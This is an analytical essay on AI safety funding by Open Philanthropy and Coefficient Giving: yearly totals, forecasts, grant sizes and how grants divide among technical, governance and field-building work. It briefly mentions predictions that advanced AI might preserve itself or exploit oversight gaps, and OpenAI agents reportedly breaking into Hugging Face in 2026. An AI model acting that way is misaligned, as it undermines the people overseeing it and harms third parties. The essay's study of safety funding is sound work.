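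In 2022 Open Philanthropy also made 44 grants worth $72.5 million under "Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism)", the old name of its capacity-building programme. Counting them as AI spending would double the year's total to about $145 million. Some of that money clearly belongs there, such as $2 million for BlueDot Impact and its courses on AI safety. Much of the rest paid for office space, scholarships, a summer programme on rational thinking and similar items that were only partly related to AI, or not at all. The true figure for 2022 is between $72 million and $145 million, depending on how dozens of grants are classified.

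McAleese puts the 2023 total at $46 million, 36% less than the 2022 total under the AI label. McAleese's examples include $6.9 million for Epoch, $4.0 million for the Center for AI Safety and $2.6 million for EleutherAI, a research group that was trying to understand how AI models work internally. Good Ventures' *Grants Database* also lists two large grants from April: $5.5 million to the RAND Corporation for fellowships and research on emerging technology, and $5 million to the US National Science Foundation. These five grants come to about $24 million, just over half of the 2023 total.

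The $46 million very likely already includes Open Philanthropy's share of the National Science Foundation's safety programme, because Good Ventures lists that money as an ordinary AI grant.

The lower total for 2023 shows that Open Philanthropy committed a third less new money under this definition. Budgets at the organisations it supported could still have held steady or even risen. If the CSET and CHAI grants are spread across years as above, they provided another $24 million in 2023, all of it committed in 2019 or 2021. Some of the $46 million committed in 2023 was also for work in later years.

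### Grilo's forecast for 2025

In July 2022 Grilo extended the line through the 2015 to 2021 totals to predict spending of $105 million in 2025 and $170 million in 2030. At the time, forecasters on the prediction website Metaculus expected $70.4 million and $125 million for those years.

Grilo reported an R² of about 40% and a p-value of 0.114. The p-value means that if spending had no real trend, totals this scattered would still produce a slope at least this steep about 11% of the time. Grilo subtracted the p-value from one and described the result as 90% confidence that annual spending had grown. That overstates the evidence, because a p-value doesn't give the probability that a trend is real. Spending was still clearly much higher in 2021 than in 2015.

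The size of the trend was much less certain than its direction. Grilo gives a slope of $9.34 million a year with a standard error of $4.88 million. With only seven data points, the 90% confidence interval runs from just below zero to about $19 million a year. Predictions for any one future year are even less certain, because a single year can be far above or below the trend line. The same method gives a 90% range for 2025 of roughly $10 million to $200 million.

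Those ranges are also reliable only if the totals scatter regularly around the line, and they don't. Each peak came from one to three grants, and approving the largest of them on a different date would have moved tens of millions of dollars into another year. The last point, 2021, has a particularly strong effect. Without it, the slope of the estimated series falls by about a third and its R² falls from roughly 47% to 23%.

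Grilo's other regression, on the size of individual grants, showed no meaningful trend, with an R² of 0.4%. Grilo also tested the distribution of grant sizes and found that it isn't normal but could well be lognormal, a distribution in which most values are small and a few are very large. Annual totals of such grants will be uneven even if the funder's plans are steady.

The line implies about $71 million for 2022, close to the recorded $72.3 million. For 2023 it implies about $82 million, nearly 80% more than McAleese's total. For 2025 the forecast was too low, as the funder's own figure of $351 million is 3.3 times the forecast and well above the 90% range.

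The forecast and the outcome cover different sets of grants. Grilo counted everything under the AI label, which included governance work such as CSET's and excluded the capacity-building programme. The funder's $351 million is for technical safety, security and field-building, so it probably includes grants from outside that label and may leave out some governance grants. But the forecast would be accurate only if Grilo's method excluded about 70% of the $351 million.

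A more likely explanation is that growth stopped being roughly linear. In Grilo's model, spending grew by about $9 million a year before inflation. Between 2024 and 2025, the funder's own total rose by $183 million, almost 20 times as much.

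## Annual totals from 2024 to 2026

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to AI work in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. In September 2026 it expected to commit more than $1 billion that year, which would be about six times the 2024 total.

| Period | Committed ($ million) | Change from previous year | Average per month ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 168 | – | 14 |
| 2025 | 351 | +109% | 29 |
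| 2026 (projected) | over 1,000 | at least +185% | at least 83 |
| August 2026 alone | 352 | – | 352 |
| Other 11 months of 2026 (projected) | over 648 | – | at least 59 |

In August 2026 the funder committed $1 million more than in the whole of 2025. August is not a good guide to future months, since twelve such months would come to $4.2 billion, about twice what the funder expects to give to all its causes this year. But August accounts for only part of the growth. If the 2026 total ends up just over $1 billion, the other eleven months will average about $59 million, twice the monthly average for 2025.

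Large multi-year grants account for part of the increase. Coefficient Giving names four recent ones: $160 million for Resolution (a new alignment research organisation), the renewals for Redwood Research and Epoch AI, and $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman's institute. The four total more than $308 million. Without them, the projected total would still be around $700 million, double the 2025 figure.

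The 2026 total is a projection made with almost four months of the year left. Outsiders can't tell how much of the billion was already certain at that point, and the funder doesn't appear to have published a newer total as of late November.

### A slow 2024 and a catch-up in 2025

Growth in 2025 looks fast partly because 2024 was slow. In Open Philanthropy's review of 2024, Berger wrote that it had committed roughly $50 million to technical AI safety research that year and that this was "too slow". One reason was that Open Philanthropy tried to hire a senior outsider with long experience in technical AI safety, failed to find one, and put Peter Favaloro in charge of the technical grants late in the year.

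The other reason was disappointment with earlier technical grants. Berger thought his organisation had been slow to notice that better AI models were changing the value of this research. Researchers had long predicted, for example, that advanced systems might try to preserve themselves or exploit gaps in human oversight. With more capable models, they could start to test such predictions experimentally and try countermeasures.

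The technical team responded with a request for proposals, a public invitation to apply for money in listed research areas. According to Coefficient Giving's page for the request, the planned budget was about $40 million over five months, with much more available if the applications were good enough. Researchers could ask for anything from credits for running AI models to start-up money for a new organisation. Applications closed on 15 April 2025.

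Technical commitments more than tripled, from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, and Coefficient Giving attributes part of the growth to the request for proposals. This $111 million increase is about three-fifths of the increase in the funder's overall AI total, assuming that total includes all the technical grants. The request probably wasn't the only source of the growth, because $157 million is almost four times its planned budget. In November 2025, seven months after applications closed, Redwood alone received $36 million, according to Smith.

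The 109% growth in 2025 was partly due to low spending in 2024. If Open Philanthropy had spent twice as much on technical research in 2024, its AI total for that year would have been about $214 million, and growth in 2025 would have been about 64%. A low starting point can't explain the increase in 2026, because 2025 was already a record year.

### The reasons for the 2026 increase

One of the two reasons Coefficient Giving gives for the urgency of its AI work is that many experts now expect transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society on the scale of an industrial revolution, sooner than they did before. The head of its AI and biosecurity grantmaking also expects it sooner, because of rapid technical progress, AI systems that write software with little supervision, and the leading AI companies' revenue growth. The grantmaking head is unsure of these projections and thinks most of the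 work would be worth doing even if transformative AI took much longer.

Berger had described a similar change of mind in his March 2026 letter. He had begun each of the previous few years half expecting AI progress to slow down, but it hadn't. He added in a footnote that expecting a trend to continue because it has continued so far can also drive financial bubbles.

Shorter timelines explain why the funder wanted to spend more, but not why it was able to. Berger already held these views in March, but thought AI giving might not rise much that year. The later increase must be at least partly due to something that changed after March or something whose effect he underestimated.

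Faster approvals are a plausible explanation. In spring 2026, two staff members led a project to speed up grantmaking. It shortened investigations and removed steps that caused delays, especially for grants that were clearly good enough. The technical team had already tried a different approval process for its 2025 request for proposals. The reduction to one sign-off besides the investigator's was part of the same effort.

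Faster approvals have a lasting benefit because each investigator can handle more grants. They also produce a one-time increase, because if investigations become two months shorter, grants that would have been made the following January and February move into the current year. At the 2025 rate, that would add about $58 million, less than a tenth of the expected increase of at least $649 million.

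The funder is also making much larger grants. Of all the GCR grants over $20 million it had ever made by September 2026, most were made that year. Its staff now encourage strong recipients to ask for more money, including for computing and higher salaries. Not all of this extra money buys more research. If a laboratory raises salaries to compete with AI companies, its budget can grow much faster than its staff, although the higher pay may attract or keep better people.

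All of this required more money from Good Ventures, which the September post doesn't list among its reasons. In March 2025 Berger called it an open question whether his organisation should advise Good Ventures to spend significantly faster to reduce AI risks. A year later he described Good Ventures as "eager to accelerate" its giving and said that nearly every fund had a higher budget for 2026. The decision to release more money therefore probably came before many of the changes that helped staff spend it.

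The other reason in the September post is that the funder expects a wave of donations from people who have become rich from AI. Organisations need time to hire and plan, so the funder thinks money now is worth more to them than money in two years. If they grow now, they will also be better able to use the new donations.

This plan is reasonable if the donations come. If they don't, the recipients will have larger payrolls, and the funder will have to either support them at the new level or let them shrink. The plan also makes the funder's spending depend partly on a forecast of how much others will donate.

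### What the March letter got wrong

Berger wrote in March 2026 that the funder's AI giving might not "increase dramatically in 2026". He argued that grantmakers could spend their time giving more to existing recipients, which moves money quickly, or helping to start new organisations. New organisations take much more work per dollar at first but might absorb far more money in 2027 and 2028. Some teams planned to concentrate on existing recipients and others on new ones. Berger hoped for a large increase in 2026 but preferred growth in later years if he had to choose.

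Six months later, the funder expected AI commitments to almost triple. Berger had described a possibility and given no number, so his statement wasn't exactly a failed forecast. "AI giving" may also have included governance grants that the September series leaves out. Still, he was the chief executive, he knew the year's budgets, and ten weeks of the year had already passed. If he thought a year without dramatic growth was a serious possibility, the funder's internal plans were a poor guide to its annual total.

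The choice between existing and new recipients mattered less than he thought. The funder gave more to established organisations such as Redwood and Epoch, but its largest AI safety grant ever went to Resolution, a new organisation. New organisations usually need years before they can use large sums, but Resolution received a commitment of $160 million at the start, about 16% of the total in a $1 billion year.

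Simple extrapolation can therefore give forecasts that are too low or too high. Grilo's straight-line forecast for 2025 was far too low, while a curve fitted to the last three years would overestimate future spending. If the total kept growing at its average rate since 2024, it would reach about $2.4 billion in 2027, more than the funder expects to give to all causes in 2026. That would require a large increase in its total budget or deep cuts to other causes.

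A forecast for 2027 therefore has a wide range, perhaps from $700 million to well over $2 billion. The lower figure is roughly the projected 2026 total without the four named grants. News about budgets and new donors would narrow the range more than another year of data would.

### Staff time

Coefficient Giving says that staff time is the main thing preventing it from increasing its impact. Open Philanthropy grew from just over 100 people to nearly 150 during 2024, and in March 2026 Berger planned to hire about 70 more that year. These numbers cover all causes and support staff, so they don't show how many people work on AI grants. But the number of AI grantmakers is very unlikely to have grown as fast as AI commitments, which are on track to be six times their 2024 level.

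Hiring is difficult because AI companies want the same people. Some candidates think safety work at a large AI company is about as useful as grantmaking, and the company may offer them millions of dollars a year. Berger said the funder couldn't match this but was considering higher pay. It also lost three experienced AI strategists, Tom Davidson, Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith, in 2025. Berger was glad that other organisations could be good places for people like them to work, but he felt a growing need for researchers who could turn broad ideas about AI into funding plans.

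The funder could triple its commitments without tripling its staff because the size of a grant is much more flexible than the number of grants that staff can investigate. In 2025 the technical team made more than 200 grants totaling $157 million, an average of less than $800,000. The grant to Resolution was larger than all of them combined.

Larger grants let a small team keep raising the annual total, but they also make more of the money depend on a few judgements. A large grant may deserve several times as much scrutiny as a small one, but it won't get 200 times as much. Faster approvals add to this risk, because fewer people have the chance to notice a mistake. The funder thinks decisions should be made closer to the staff who know the most about each grant. That could make decisions better as well as faster, but the 2026 grants are too recent to show whether it has.

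### The supply of organisations to fund

More grantmakers would help only if there were enough good projects to fund. Before the 2025 expansion, Favaloro agreed with a critic that technical grantmaking had been "too bottlenecked" by a shortage of staff. But he added that when his team looked for opportunities it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects ready for funding.

The shortage of grantmakers and the shortage of proposals are hard to separate, because the first can cause the second a year or two later. Researchers are less likely to leave a job and start an organisation if the main funder in their field has almost nobody to read their proposal. Technical grants grew strongly after the request for proposals, which fits this explanation, but better AI models were also making more research possible in the same period.

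By September 2026, the funder described a different shortage, with more promising projects than people to work on them. It also expected to keep rejecting many proposals, including good ones, to concentrate on the most important. Its spending therefore depends on more than how much money it has, and the annual total could level off if good projects become harder to find.

Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* (2026) aims to increase the supply by calling for people to found ambitious AI safety organisations and work on important problems that nobody is currently responsible for. The funder particularly hopes to attract staff from the leading AI companies. They would give up the most pay by leaving, though shares in a successful company may make the move easier to afford.

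New organisations can take a long time to grow. MATS, a mentored research programme for newcomers to AI safety, began as a side project of people connected with a Stanford initiative. Open Philanthropy made its first grant, of $250,000, in 2019. The first group had five fellows, and the programme had no permanent full-time staff. MATS now runs several groups a year of around 100 people each, and reports that over 80% of its former fellows work full-time in AI safety and security.

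If organisations started through Project Tailwind grow at that speed, they won't have much effect on annual spending until the 2030s. A new organisation can start much larger when the funder already trusts its leader, as Resolution did. Project Tailwind's effect on the 2027 and 2028 totals will depend on how many founders it can find whom the funder already trusts.

### The expected wave of AI money

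The estimates of new giving come mostly from Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe. She estimated that the stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI would create about $370 billion in new charitable assets. Berger told Smith that if donors spent 10% of this each year, they would give about $40 billion a year, four or five times as much as the Gates Foundation. *How the AI mega-IPOs could reshape philanthropy*, in Spear's, reports a range of $37 billion to $100 billion a year from Ransohoff's work. These figures cover all charitable giving, and AI safety would get only part of it.

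Berger said that the funder had "basically no idea" how much money would reach it, because Anthropic's potential donors are separate individuals who will make their own choices.

Anthropic has since listed at a record valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price, according to WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at that valuation, into a public benefit fund.

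Most of this money isn't available yet. Many of Anthropic's 5,300 employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, so the share price then will matter more than the listing price. Spear's reports that more than 60 current and former employees have pledged to give away 10% of their wealth. That number is equal to about 1% of the current workforce, although others may give without signing the pledge. Before the listing, the philanthropy consultant Ben Morton Wright told the magazine that he had seen no hard evidence of billions going to major problems.

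Estimates of the value of the founders' pledge can also change quickly. Before the listing, Spear's used Forbes estimates to value the pledge at $86.8 billion. Its value at the listing price is 29% higher, although the founders had promised the same share of their wealth. The value would fall if the share price fell.

### What an AI crash would do

Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that independent scrutiny of AI is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations", meaning that its funding is coming to depend on the value of leading AI companies. Her example is Redwood, which helped to investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into the developer platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Coefficient Giving pays for much of Redwood's work and expects new money from people with shares in AI companies. If those shares collapse, organisations that check the companies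 could lose income.

Chen asked people with relevant experience how likely such a crash was, giving the example of an 80% fall in the value or revenue of the leading AI companies within two years. One of them passed on a 10% estimate from Anthropic's Claude model but would have guessed higher. A risk of 10% or more is large enough to matter to an organisation hiring for several years ahead, although this isn't a careful forecast.

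The damage would depend partly on how much of the present donors' wealth is in AI. Chen suspects that Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, another major donor to AI safety, are heavily exposed. The known Anthropic stake doesn't show whether Moskovitz and Tuna are. Forbes India's *Change agents* puts it at about $500 million, or 2% of a total of roughly $21.5 billion that also includes Moskovitz's personal fortune and Good Ventures. Anthropic's value has risen a great deal since then, but even if the stake had grown tenfold and nothing else had changed, it would be about a fifth of the total.

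Much of the couple's other wealth came from Facebook, now Meta, which is also a major AI developer. A crash in AI shares would probably pull down other shares too, so owning those would give only partial protection. If Good Ventures spent $2 billion a year from its roughly $10 billion and earned nothing on the rest, the money would last five years. After a 50% fall, it would last two and a half years, although the couple could add more from their personal fortune.

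A second version of the argument is about when the money is needed. *Does EA’s funding base have the wrong correlation structure* argues that donations matter most if advanced AI goes badly, and that AI shares would probably collapse in that case. Donors would then have less money when their help was urgent than when things were going smoothly.

The usual reply is that a crash would probably mean AI had turned out less powerful than investors expected. Dangerous systems would then be further away, and safety organisations would need less money in the short term. One person Chen consulted said that funding might be "worth much less in that world". Conversely, if AI progresses faster than expected, AI shares will probably rise, and donors who own them will have more to give when the risks are growing. Some donors hold AI shares for this reason, a strategy called mission hedging.

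The reply is strong if the crash happens because AI systems stop improving and customers therefore stop paying. It is much weaker if the crash is caused by high borrowing costs, or by a government shutting down one company in favour of a rival, a case Chen himself raises. AI systems could then remain just as capable while the organisations studying their dangers lost money. A serious accident could also destroy an AI company's value just when outside investigators were most needed.

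The funder now plans to give away its own shares in AI companies, but that won't remove this risk because it doesn't change what its donors own.

For now, a crash would threaten future growth more than existing grants. Good Ventures supplied about four-fifths of the money the funder directed in 2025, and most Anthropic employees haven't yet been able to give away most of their shares. The commitments to Redwood and Epoch cover two and three years, so both organisations would have time to adjust if a crash came soon. Organisations that expand in expectation of new donors in 2027 have less protection, because they will have hired staff before the money arrives.

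## The division among technical, governance and field-building grants

The most reliable figures for any of the three purposes are Coefficient Giving's totals for technical AI safety, which were $46 million in 2024 and $157 million in 2025.

If the AI totals of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 include all of the technical grants, those grants rose from 27% of the total to 45%. Technical grants more than tripled, while the rest of the total grew by 59%, from $122 million to $194 million.

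The funder has not published similar figures for governance or field-building. Estimating them requires sorting individual grants, and the result depends heavily on the sorting rule. It also depends on whether the $351 million includes any governance grants.

### Does the funder's total include governance?

The September 2026 post that gives these totals mentions safety, security and field-building but leaves out governance, which the funder normally includes. Coefficient Giving's *AI Program Update* (2025), for example, lists technical research, governance and policy, and capacity building as three lines of work.

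The Epoch AI renewal, which Coefficient Giving uses as an example of its growth, suggests that the total includes at least some governance money. Luke Muehlhauser, who has long led the funder's governance work, was one of the two people who recommended the renewal. The September post also introduces Caleb Watney, a new hire who will lead AI policy work in Washington. The post clearly covers governance work, but the total could still leave out governance grants.

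In the September post, "security" could mean protecting AI systems from theft and misuse, but it could just as easily have a broader meaning. *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, by Berger and Oehlsen, uses "safety and security" for the whole field, including national policy and proposed international institutions.

In a May 2026 recruitment post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, the leader of the governance team expected about $1 billion in AI grants from Good Ventures that year. The September projection was also about $1 billion, which is consistent with both figures covering the same teams. But these are round numbers, and the funder's plans could easily have grown in the four months between the posts, so the figures may cover different teams.

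It is therefore unknown whether the total includes governance grants, though it probably includes some, given the Epoch example. If it excludes them, the 27% and 45% are too high as shares of all AI spending. The public count of about $400 million for 2025 includes the AI fund's governance grants, and technical grants would be 39% of that.

The rise in the technical share is much more certain than its level. If the totals exclude governance and the funder spent nothing on governance in 2024, governance grants would have had to reach about $222 million in 2025 for the technical share to stay at 27%. Any governance spending in 2024 would raise that amount. Growth on that scale is very unlikely, because the whole public record for 2025 includes only about $49 million more than the funder's total.

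### Three ways to sort a grant

A single grant can fit more than one of these categories, because "technical" and "governance" describe subjects while "field-building" describes an activity. For example, Longterm Wiki's *ERA* records about $2.3 million for two research fellowships on risks from advanced AI and a conference on technical AI governance. The fellowships are field-building, but the fellows may study either subject.

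For the categories to add up to 100%, each grant must be counted in only one. The simplest method is to sort grants by the team that made them, which is how the funder calculates its technical totals. In 2025 the technical, governance and capacity-building teams invited proposals separately. This method is hard for outsiders to use because the public record lists a grant's focus area but not the team that made it.

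The teams' work also overlaps. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* lists "technical AI governance" among the six areas in which the governance team wanted proposals. Field-building overlaps with research too. In Open Philanthropy's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*, the capacity-building team says that it doesn't mainly fund research, but that "the line can be fuzzy" and many of its grants will probably support some. The team that funds a project can therefore depend on where its founders applied, although staff may redirect an application to another team.

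Another way to divide the grants is by their stated purpose. This is closer to what most people want to know, but it doesn't work for general support grants. Many grant descriptions also list several purposes without giving a budget for each.

Another method classifies grants by the kind of recipient, counting everything given to a think tank as governance and everything given to a research lab as technical. This is quick and works for general support, but it fails when an organisation does something outside its usual field, as RAND did in 2025.

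Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing* (2026) records a $10 million gift over three years for Canary, a RAND project that develops ways to evaluate AI systems and tests them for dangerous capabilities. The gift counts as governance if classified by recipient, because RAND is a policy research organisation. Its purpose is technical, although RAND plans to share the findings with policymakers. The description doesn't identify the team that chose the gift.

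### The FAR.AI grant

FAR.AI is a non-profit research organisation founded in 2022. In September 2025 Open Philanthropy recommended a three-year grant of $28,675,000 to it, according to Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building* (2026). That is 8% of Open Philanthropy's AI total for the year. The money is for expanding the technical research team, starting an internship and fellowship programme, and setting up a governance team, so the grant covers technical, field-building and governance work.

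FAR.AI gave more detail in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), which lists four plans:

- increasing its technical researchers from 15 to more than 30
- starting a technical governance division, which will look for ways to verify AI developers' claims about safety
- training more than 20 fellows a year
- holding three of its Alignment Workshops a year instead of two, along with other events.

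The announcement names five main supporters. But unless the total was well above $30 million, nearly all the money came from Open Philanthropy, so these are mostly plans for its grant.

Neither source gives a budget for each plan. Counting the whole grant under its main purpose adds $28.7 million to technical spending. Dividing it equally among the four plans would add only $7.2 million to technical research, $7.2 million to governance and $14.3 million to field-building. Equal shares are probably wrong, since 15 more researchers are likely to cost more than an extra workshop, but the example shows how much one classification decision can change the totals.

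If the $157 million includes the whole FAR.AI grant, moving that grant to field-building would also lower the technical share for 2025 from 45% to 37%.

Earlier grants to FAR.AI make the label look even less reliable. In April 2024, Open Philanthropy gave FAR.AI $1.8 million for events and outreach to build the fields of AI safety research and governance (Open Philanthropy, *FAR AI — AI Field Building*) and $2.16 million of general support (Longterm Wiki, *FAR.AI — General Support (2024)*). It filed both under GCR capacity building, even though FAR.AI's main work is research. The much larger 2025 grant has the AI label but pays for more field-building, so measuring field-building by label would wrongly suggest that Open Philanthropy had stopped funding it at FAR.AI.

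### How the rules change the split

The table below sorts nine grants from 2024 and 2025 in each of the three ways. One is $11,510,081 over two years for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank that works on AI standards, international governance and the control of computing power. Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (2025)* records that grant. Open Philanthropy's *University of Michigan Scalable Oversight Research* page lists an earlier grant to the institute of $828,049.

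The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) does research and trains people for governance work. Longterm Wiki's *GovAI — General Support (February 2025)* lists two general support grants totalling $2,995,207 under the broad label "Global Catastrophic Risks", but Good Ventures describes them as part of the AI programme. Longterm Wiki also lists a separate grant of $441,613 with the same conflict between label and description.

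| Recipient and purpose | $ million | By team (inferred) | By stated purpose | By recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI, research and field-building | 28.7 | Technical | Technical | Technical |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, general support | 11.5 | Governance | Governance | Governance |
| RAND, Canary | 10.0 | Unclear | Technical | Governance |
| GovAI, general support | 3.0 | Governance | Governance | Governance |
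| ERA, fellowships and conference | 2.3 | Field-building | Field-building | Field-building |
| FAR.AI, general support | 2.2 | Field-building | Technical | Technical |
| FAR.AI, events and outreach | 1.8 | Field-building | Field-building | Technical |
| ARENA, engineering training | 1.0 | Field-building | Field-building | Field-building |
| GovAI, field-building | 0.4 | Governance | Field-building | Governance |

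The team column is a guess based on each grant's focus area and subject. For grants with several stated purposes, the purpose column lists the first one named.

The nine grants total $61 million. If they are classified by purpose, 67% of the money went to technical work, 24% to governance and 9% to field-building. If they are classified by recipient, the shares are 54%, 41% and 6%. If they are classified by team, field-building's share is 12%, and the RAND gift, which is 16% of the money, could belong to either the technical or the governance team.

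Most of the difference in the governance share comes from RAND. These grants include several that are hard to classify, so the differences would probably be smaller across the whole record. But large grants to organisations that do several kinds of work are common enough that a governance share of 24% in one count and 41% in another doesn't necessarily mean the funder changed its priorities.

### An approximate split from 2015 to 2025

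No published dataset sorts all of Open Philanthropy's AI grants by purpose. The following split uses 29 well-documented entries from the public record and published reports of individual grants. Each entry counts in full under its stated purpose, or under the first one named if there are several. General support counts under the recipient's main activity. Research on AI trends counts as governance because Open Philanthropy classed an earlier grant to MIT that way and its governance team funds Epoch.

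| Period | Technical ($ million) | Governance ($ million) | Field-building ($ million) | Approximate share of the AI total covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2021 | 46 (30%) | 102 (67%) | 5 (3%) | 70% |
| 2022–2023 | 37 (55%) | 20 (30%) | 10 (14%) | 55% |
| 2025 | 75 (80%) | 15 (16%) | 4 (4%) | 26% |

In the early period, all the governance money in the table went to CSET, and most of the technical money went to OpenAI and CHAI. In 2022 and 2023, the largest technical entries were the alignment projects and Redwood, and the governance money went to MIT and Epoch. RAND's $5.5 million grant from 2023 counts as field-building because its description begins with fellowships. The 2025 row includes that year's grants from the previous table, plus Redwood's $36 million.

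The 2025 row can be checked against the funder's own technical total for that year. Technical grants make up 80% of the sample, but their true share was about 45% of the funder's total, or 39% of the public count. The sample's figure is far too high because a few large research grants are easy to find, whereas field-building consists largely of smaller grants under another label. The first two rows may have a similar error.

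Field-building's share is almost certainly higher in every period than the table shows. In 2022, for example, the capacity-building programme gave about as much as the AI programme, though not all of that money was for AI. Berger recalls that in the early years the organisation mainly funded "talent pipelines and early-stage research centers", which doesn't fit a field-building share of 3%. The disagreement is partly about definitions, since a grant to start a research centre can also count as field-building.

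The *AI safety funder bulletin* gives a public count of 226 grants for 2025. Subtracting the technical team's 200 or more would leave at most 26 for governance, field-building and everything else. The public databases probably group many small technical grants or leave them out, so a split by number of grants would be even less reliable than one by dollars.

### The funder's own estimates for governance

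Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, which Muehlhauser wrote in 2020, is a better source on governance for the early period. It lists 37 grants made since 2015 that were at least partly meant to improve AI governance. He estimated that the share of each grant supporting that work was more than 90% for 22 grants, between 35% and 90% for four, and less than 35% for the other eleven. He called these estimates "just guesses" and said that they had no official role in budgeting.

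CSET's first grant is in the top group and OpenAI's is in the middle one. The table counts all of OpenAI's $30 million as technical, but by Muehlhauser's estimate between $10.5 million and $27 million of it supported governance. Adding 90% to 100% of CSET's $55 million brings the governance total for the two grants to between $60 million and $82 million, or 43% to 59% of the roughly $139 million that Open Philanthropy committed to AI from 2015 to 2020.

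The real share was probably higher than the bottom of that range, which leaves out 21 other grants that were almost entirely for governance. Governance was therefore a very large part of early AI spending under a different method as well. That finding depends mainly on CSET, though, and Open Philanthropy warned that its governance spending varied greatly from year to year with staff time and the opportunities it found.

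Muehlhauser also said his team preferred research and advice to campaigns for particular laws because it often couldn't tell whether achieving a policy goal would be good or bad. For example, stricter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce the risk of a catastrophe, or it might move AI development to countries with lower safety standards.

Muehlhauser used a simple calculation to show how this uncertainty lowers a grant's expected benefit. Suppose a $1 million grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise does nothing. Its expected benefit is 40 units. If it also has a 20% chance of causing 100 units of harm, the expected benefit falls to 20, even though success is twice as likely as harm. He encountered this problem more often in governance than in technical research, which made good governance grants harder to find.

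Later grants suggest the funder became more willing to support particular policies. The Open Philanthropy record from about late 2024 includes $3 million for the Center for Responsible Innovation, which promotes AI issues and develops policy, and $636,000 for the Tony Blair Institute to publish papers and prepare policy briefings. Open Philanthropy also gave the Safe AI Forum $1,167,513 for AI policy work. These grants were much smaller than CSET's. Open Philanthropy could therefore have spent a smaller share of the money on governance than in 2019 while funding more organisations and more direct work on policy.

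### Barnes's count of technical grants in 2024

In October 2024, Thomas Barnes spent a few hours going through Open Philanthropy's grant database, picking out the technical safety grants and sorting them by the kind of work they supported. He found that these grants totaled $28 million so far that year, and that 68% of the money was for evaluations and benchmarks, which are tests of what AI systems can do and how they behave.

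That leaves about $9 million for all other technical research, including work on controlling AI systems or understanding how they reach their answers. Barnes found that this funding had fallen. The larger grants in the public record support this finding, because the alignment projects and Redwood alone received $25 million in 2022, almost three times as much.

Barnes concluded that very few of the technical grants were directly about making AI systems safe. He worried that an evaluation can reveal a danger without anyone acting on it. An Open Philanthropy staff member disagreed with both points, arguing that evaluations show what a model can do and how quickly models are improving, and that worrying results may lead people to put more effort into safeguards.

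The disagreement depends on whether test results change what companies and governments do. If they do, a dollar spent on evaluations could lead others to spend far more on protection. Otherwise, most of the technical money in Barnes's count went to measurement that had little effect on safety. His figures aren't enough to resolve this, because they cover what the funder paid for, not what happened afterwards.

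Berger and Oehlsen later divided the funder's AI work into three parts: visibility into what AI systems can do, safeguards against the worst outcomes, and capacity, meaning the people and institutions needed for both. Visibility includes evaluations, while safeguards include both technical protections and policy. Like Barnes, they distinguish evaluations, which only identify risks, from the safeguards needed to reduce them, but they consider visibility essential too.

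Another commenter pointed out that many grants for training technical researchers come from the GCR capacity-building programme. Barnes's method is therefore a poor measure of how much Open Philanthropy spent to bring people into technical work. This doesn't weaken his finding about the research itself, but the funder's support for the technical field was larger than $28 million.

A related complaint was that training programmes were producing hundreds of new people, but there was little money to employ them afterwards. This is plausible given the 2024 figures, when the funder's AI total included $2.70 for other purposes, much of it probably field-building, for each dollar of technical funding. In 2025 that amount fell to $1.20.

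The full-year total for 2024 was $46 million, $18 million more than Barnes had counted. Some of the extra grants came after October, and others had probably not yet appeared in the database. His definition of technical work may also have differed from the funder's.

Evaluations' share for the year was about 41% if none of the additional $18 million in later grants was for evaluations, and about 80% if all of it was. At least some of it may have been, because the record from about late 2024 includes $1,052,500 for the Algorithmic Research Group to test whether AI agents can speed up AI research, and about $829,000 for a chemistry benchmark at the University of Jena.

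Funding for technical research other than evaluations almost certainly recovered in 2025. Even if evaluations had again received 68% of the $157 million, the remaining $50 million or so would have exceeded the entire technical total for 2024. Redwood's $36 million alone was four times the $9 million that Barnes found for research other than evaluations. Redwood works on AI control, which means keeping AI systems from causing harm even if they try to, and Barnes thought this kind of research was short of money.

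Funding for evaluations also grew, as the RAND gift shows, so the 2025 share could be higher or lower than 68%. Finding out would require sorting more than 200 grants, many as small as the $100,000 that Samet Oymak received for research on AI control and supervising advanced systems. Barnes's percentage covers only the first ten months of an unusually slow year for technical grants, so it isn't a reliable guide to the much larger sums that followed.

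## Grant sizes and concentration in a few recipients

Half of Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants were for about $257,000 or less, but the average grant was $1.67 million. Both figures come from McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, which puts total spending at about $336 million. Dividing that total by the average gives roughly 200 grants.

The average grant is 6.5 times the size of the median grant because a few very large grants raise the average.

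### The lognormal model

How much of the money do those large grants take? The median and mean can't answer that alone, but they can if grant sizes follow a known pattern. If they are lognormal, as Grilo's test suggested, their logarithms form an ordinary bell curve. The width of that curve, σ, fixes the ratio between the mean and the median:

mean ÷ median = e^(σ²/2)

If grant sizes are lognormally distributed with a mean 6.5 times the median, σ is √(2 ln 6.5), or about 1.93, and each increase of one σ multiplies grant size by about 6.9. Roughly two-thirds of grants would be between $37,000 and $1.8 million, and only one in six would be larger than the mean.

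The same curve implies that the largest tenth of grants account for 74% of the money. Counting dollars instead of grants produces a bell curve of the same shape, shifted upward by σ, or 1.93, standard deviations. The largest tenth of grants starts 1.28 standard deviations above the median grant, which is 0.65 below the middle of the dollar curve, and 74% of a bell curve lies above that point.

| Grants, out of about 200 | Smallest grant in the group | Share of the money |
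|---|---|---|
| Largest 1% (2 grants) | $23 million | 35% |
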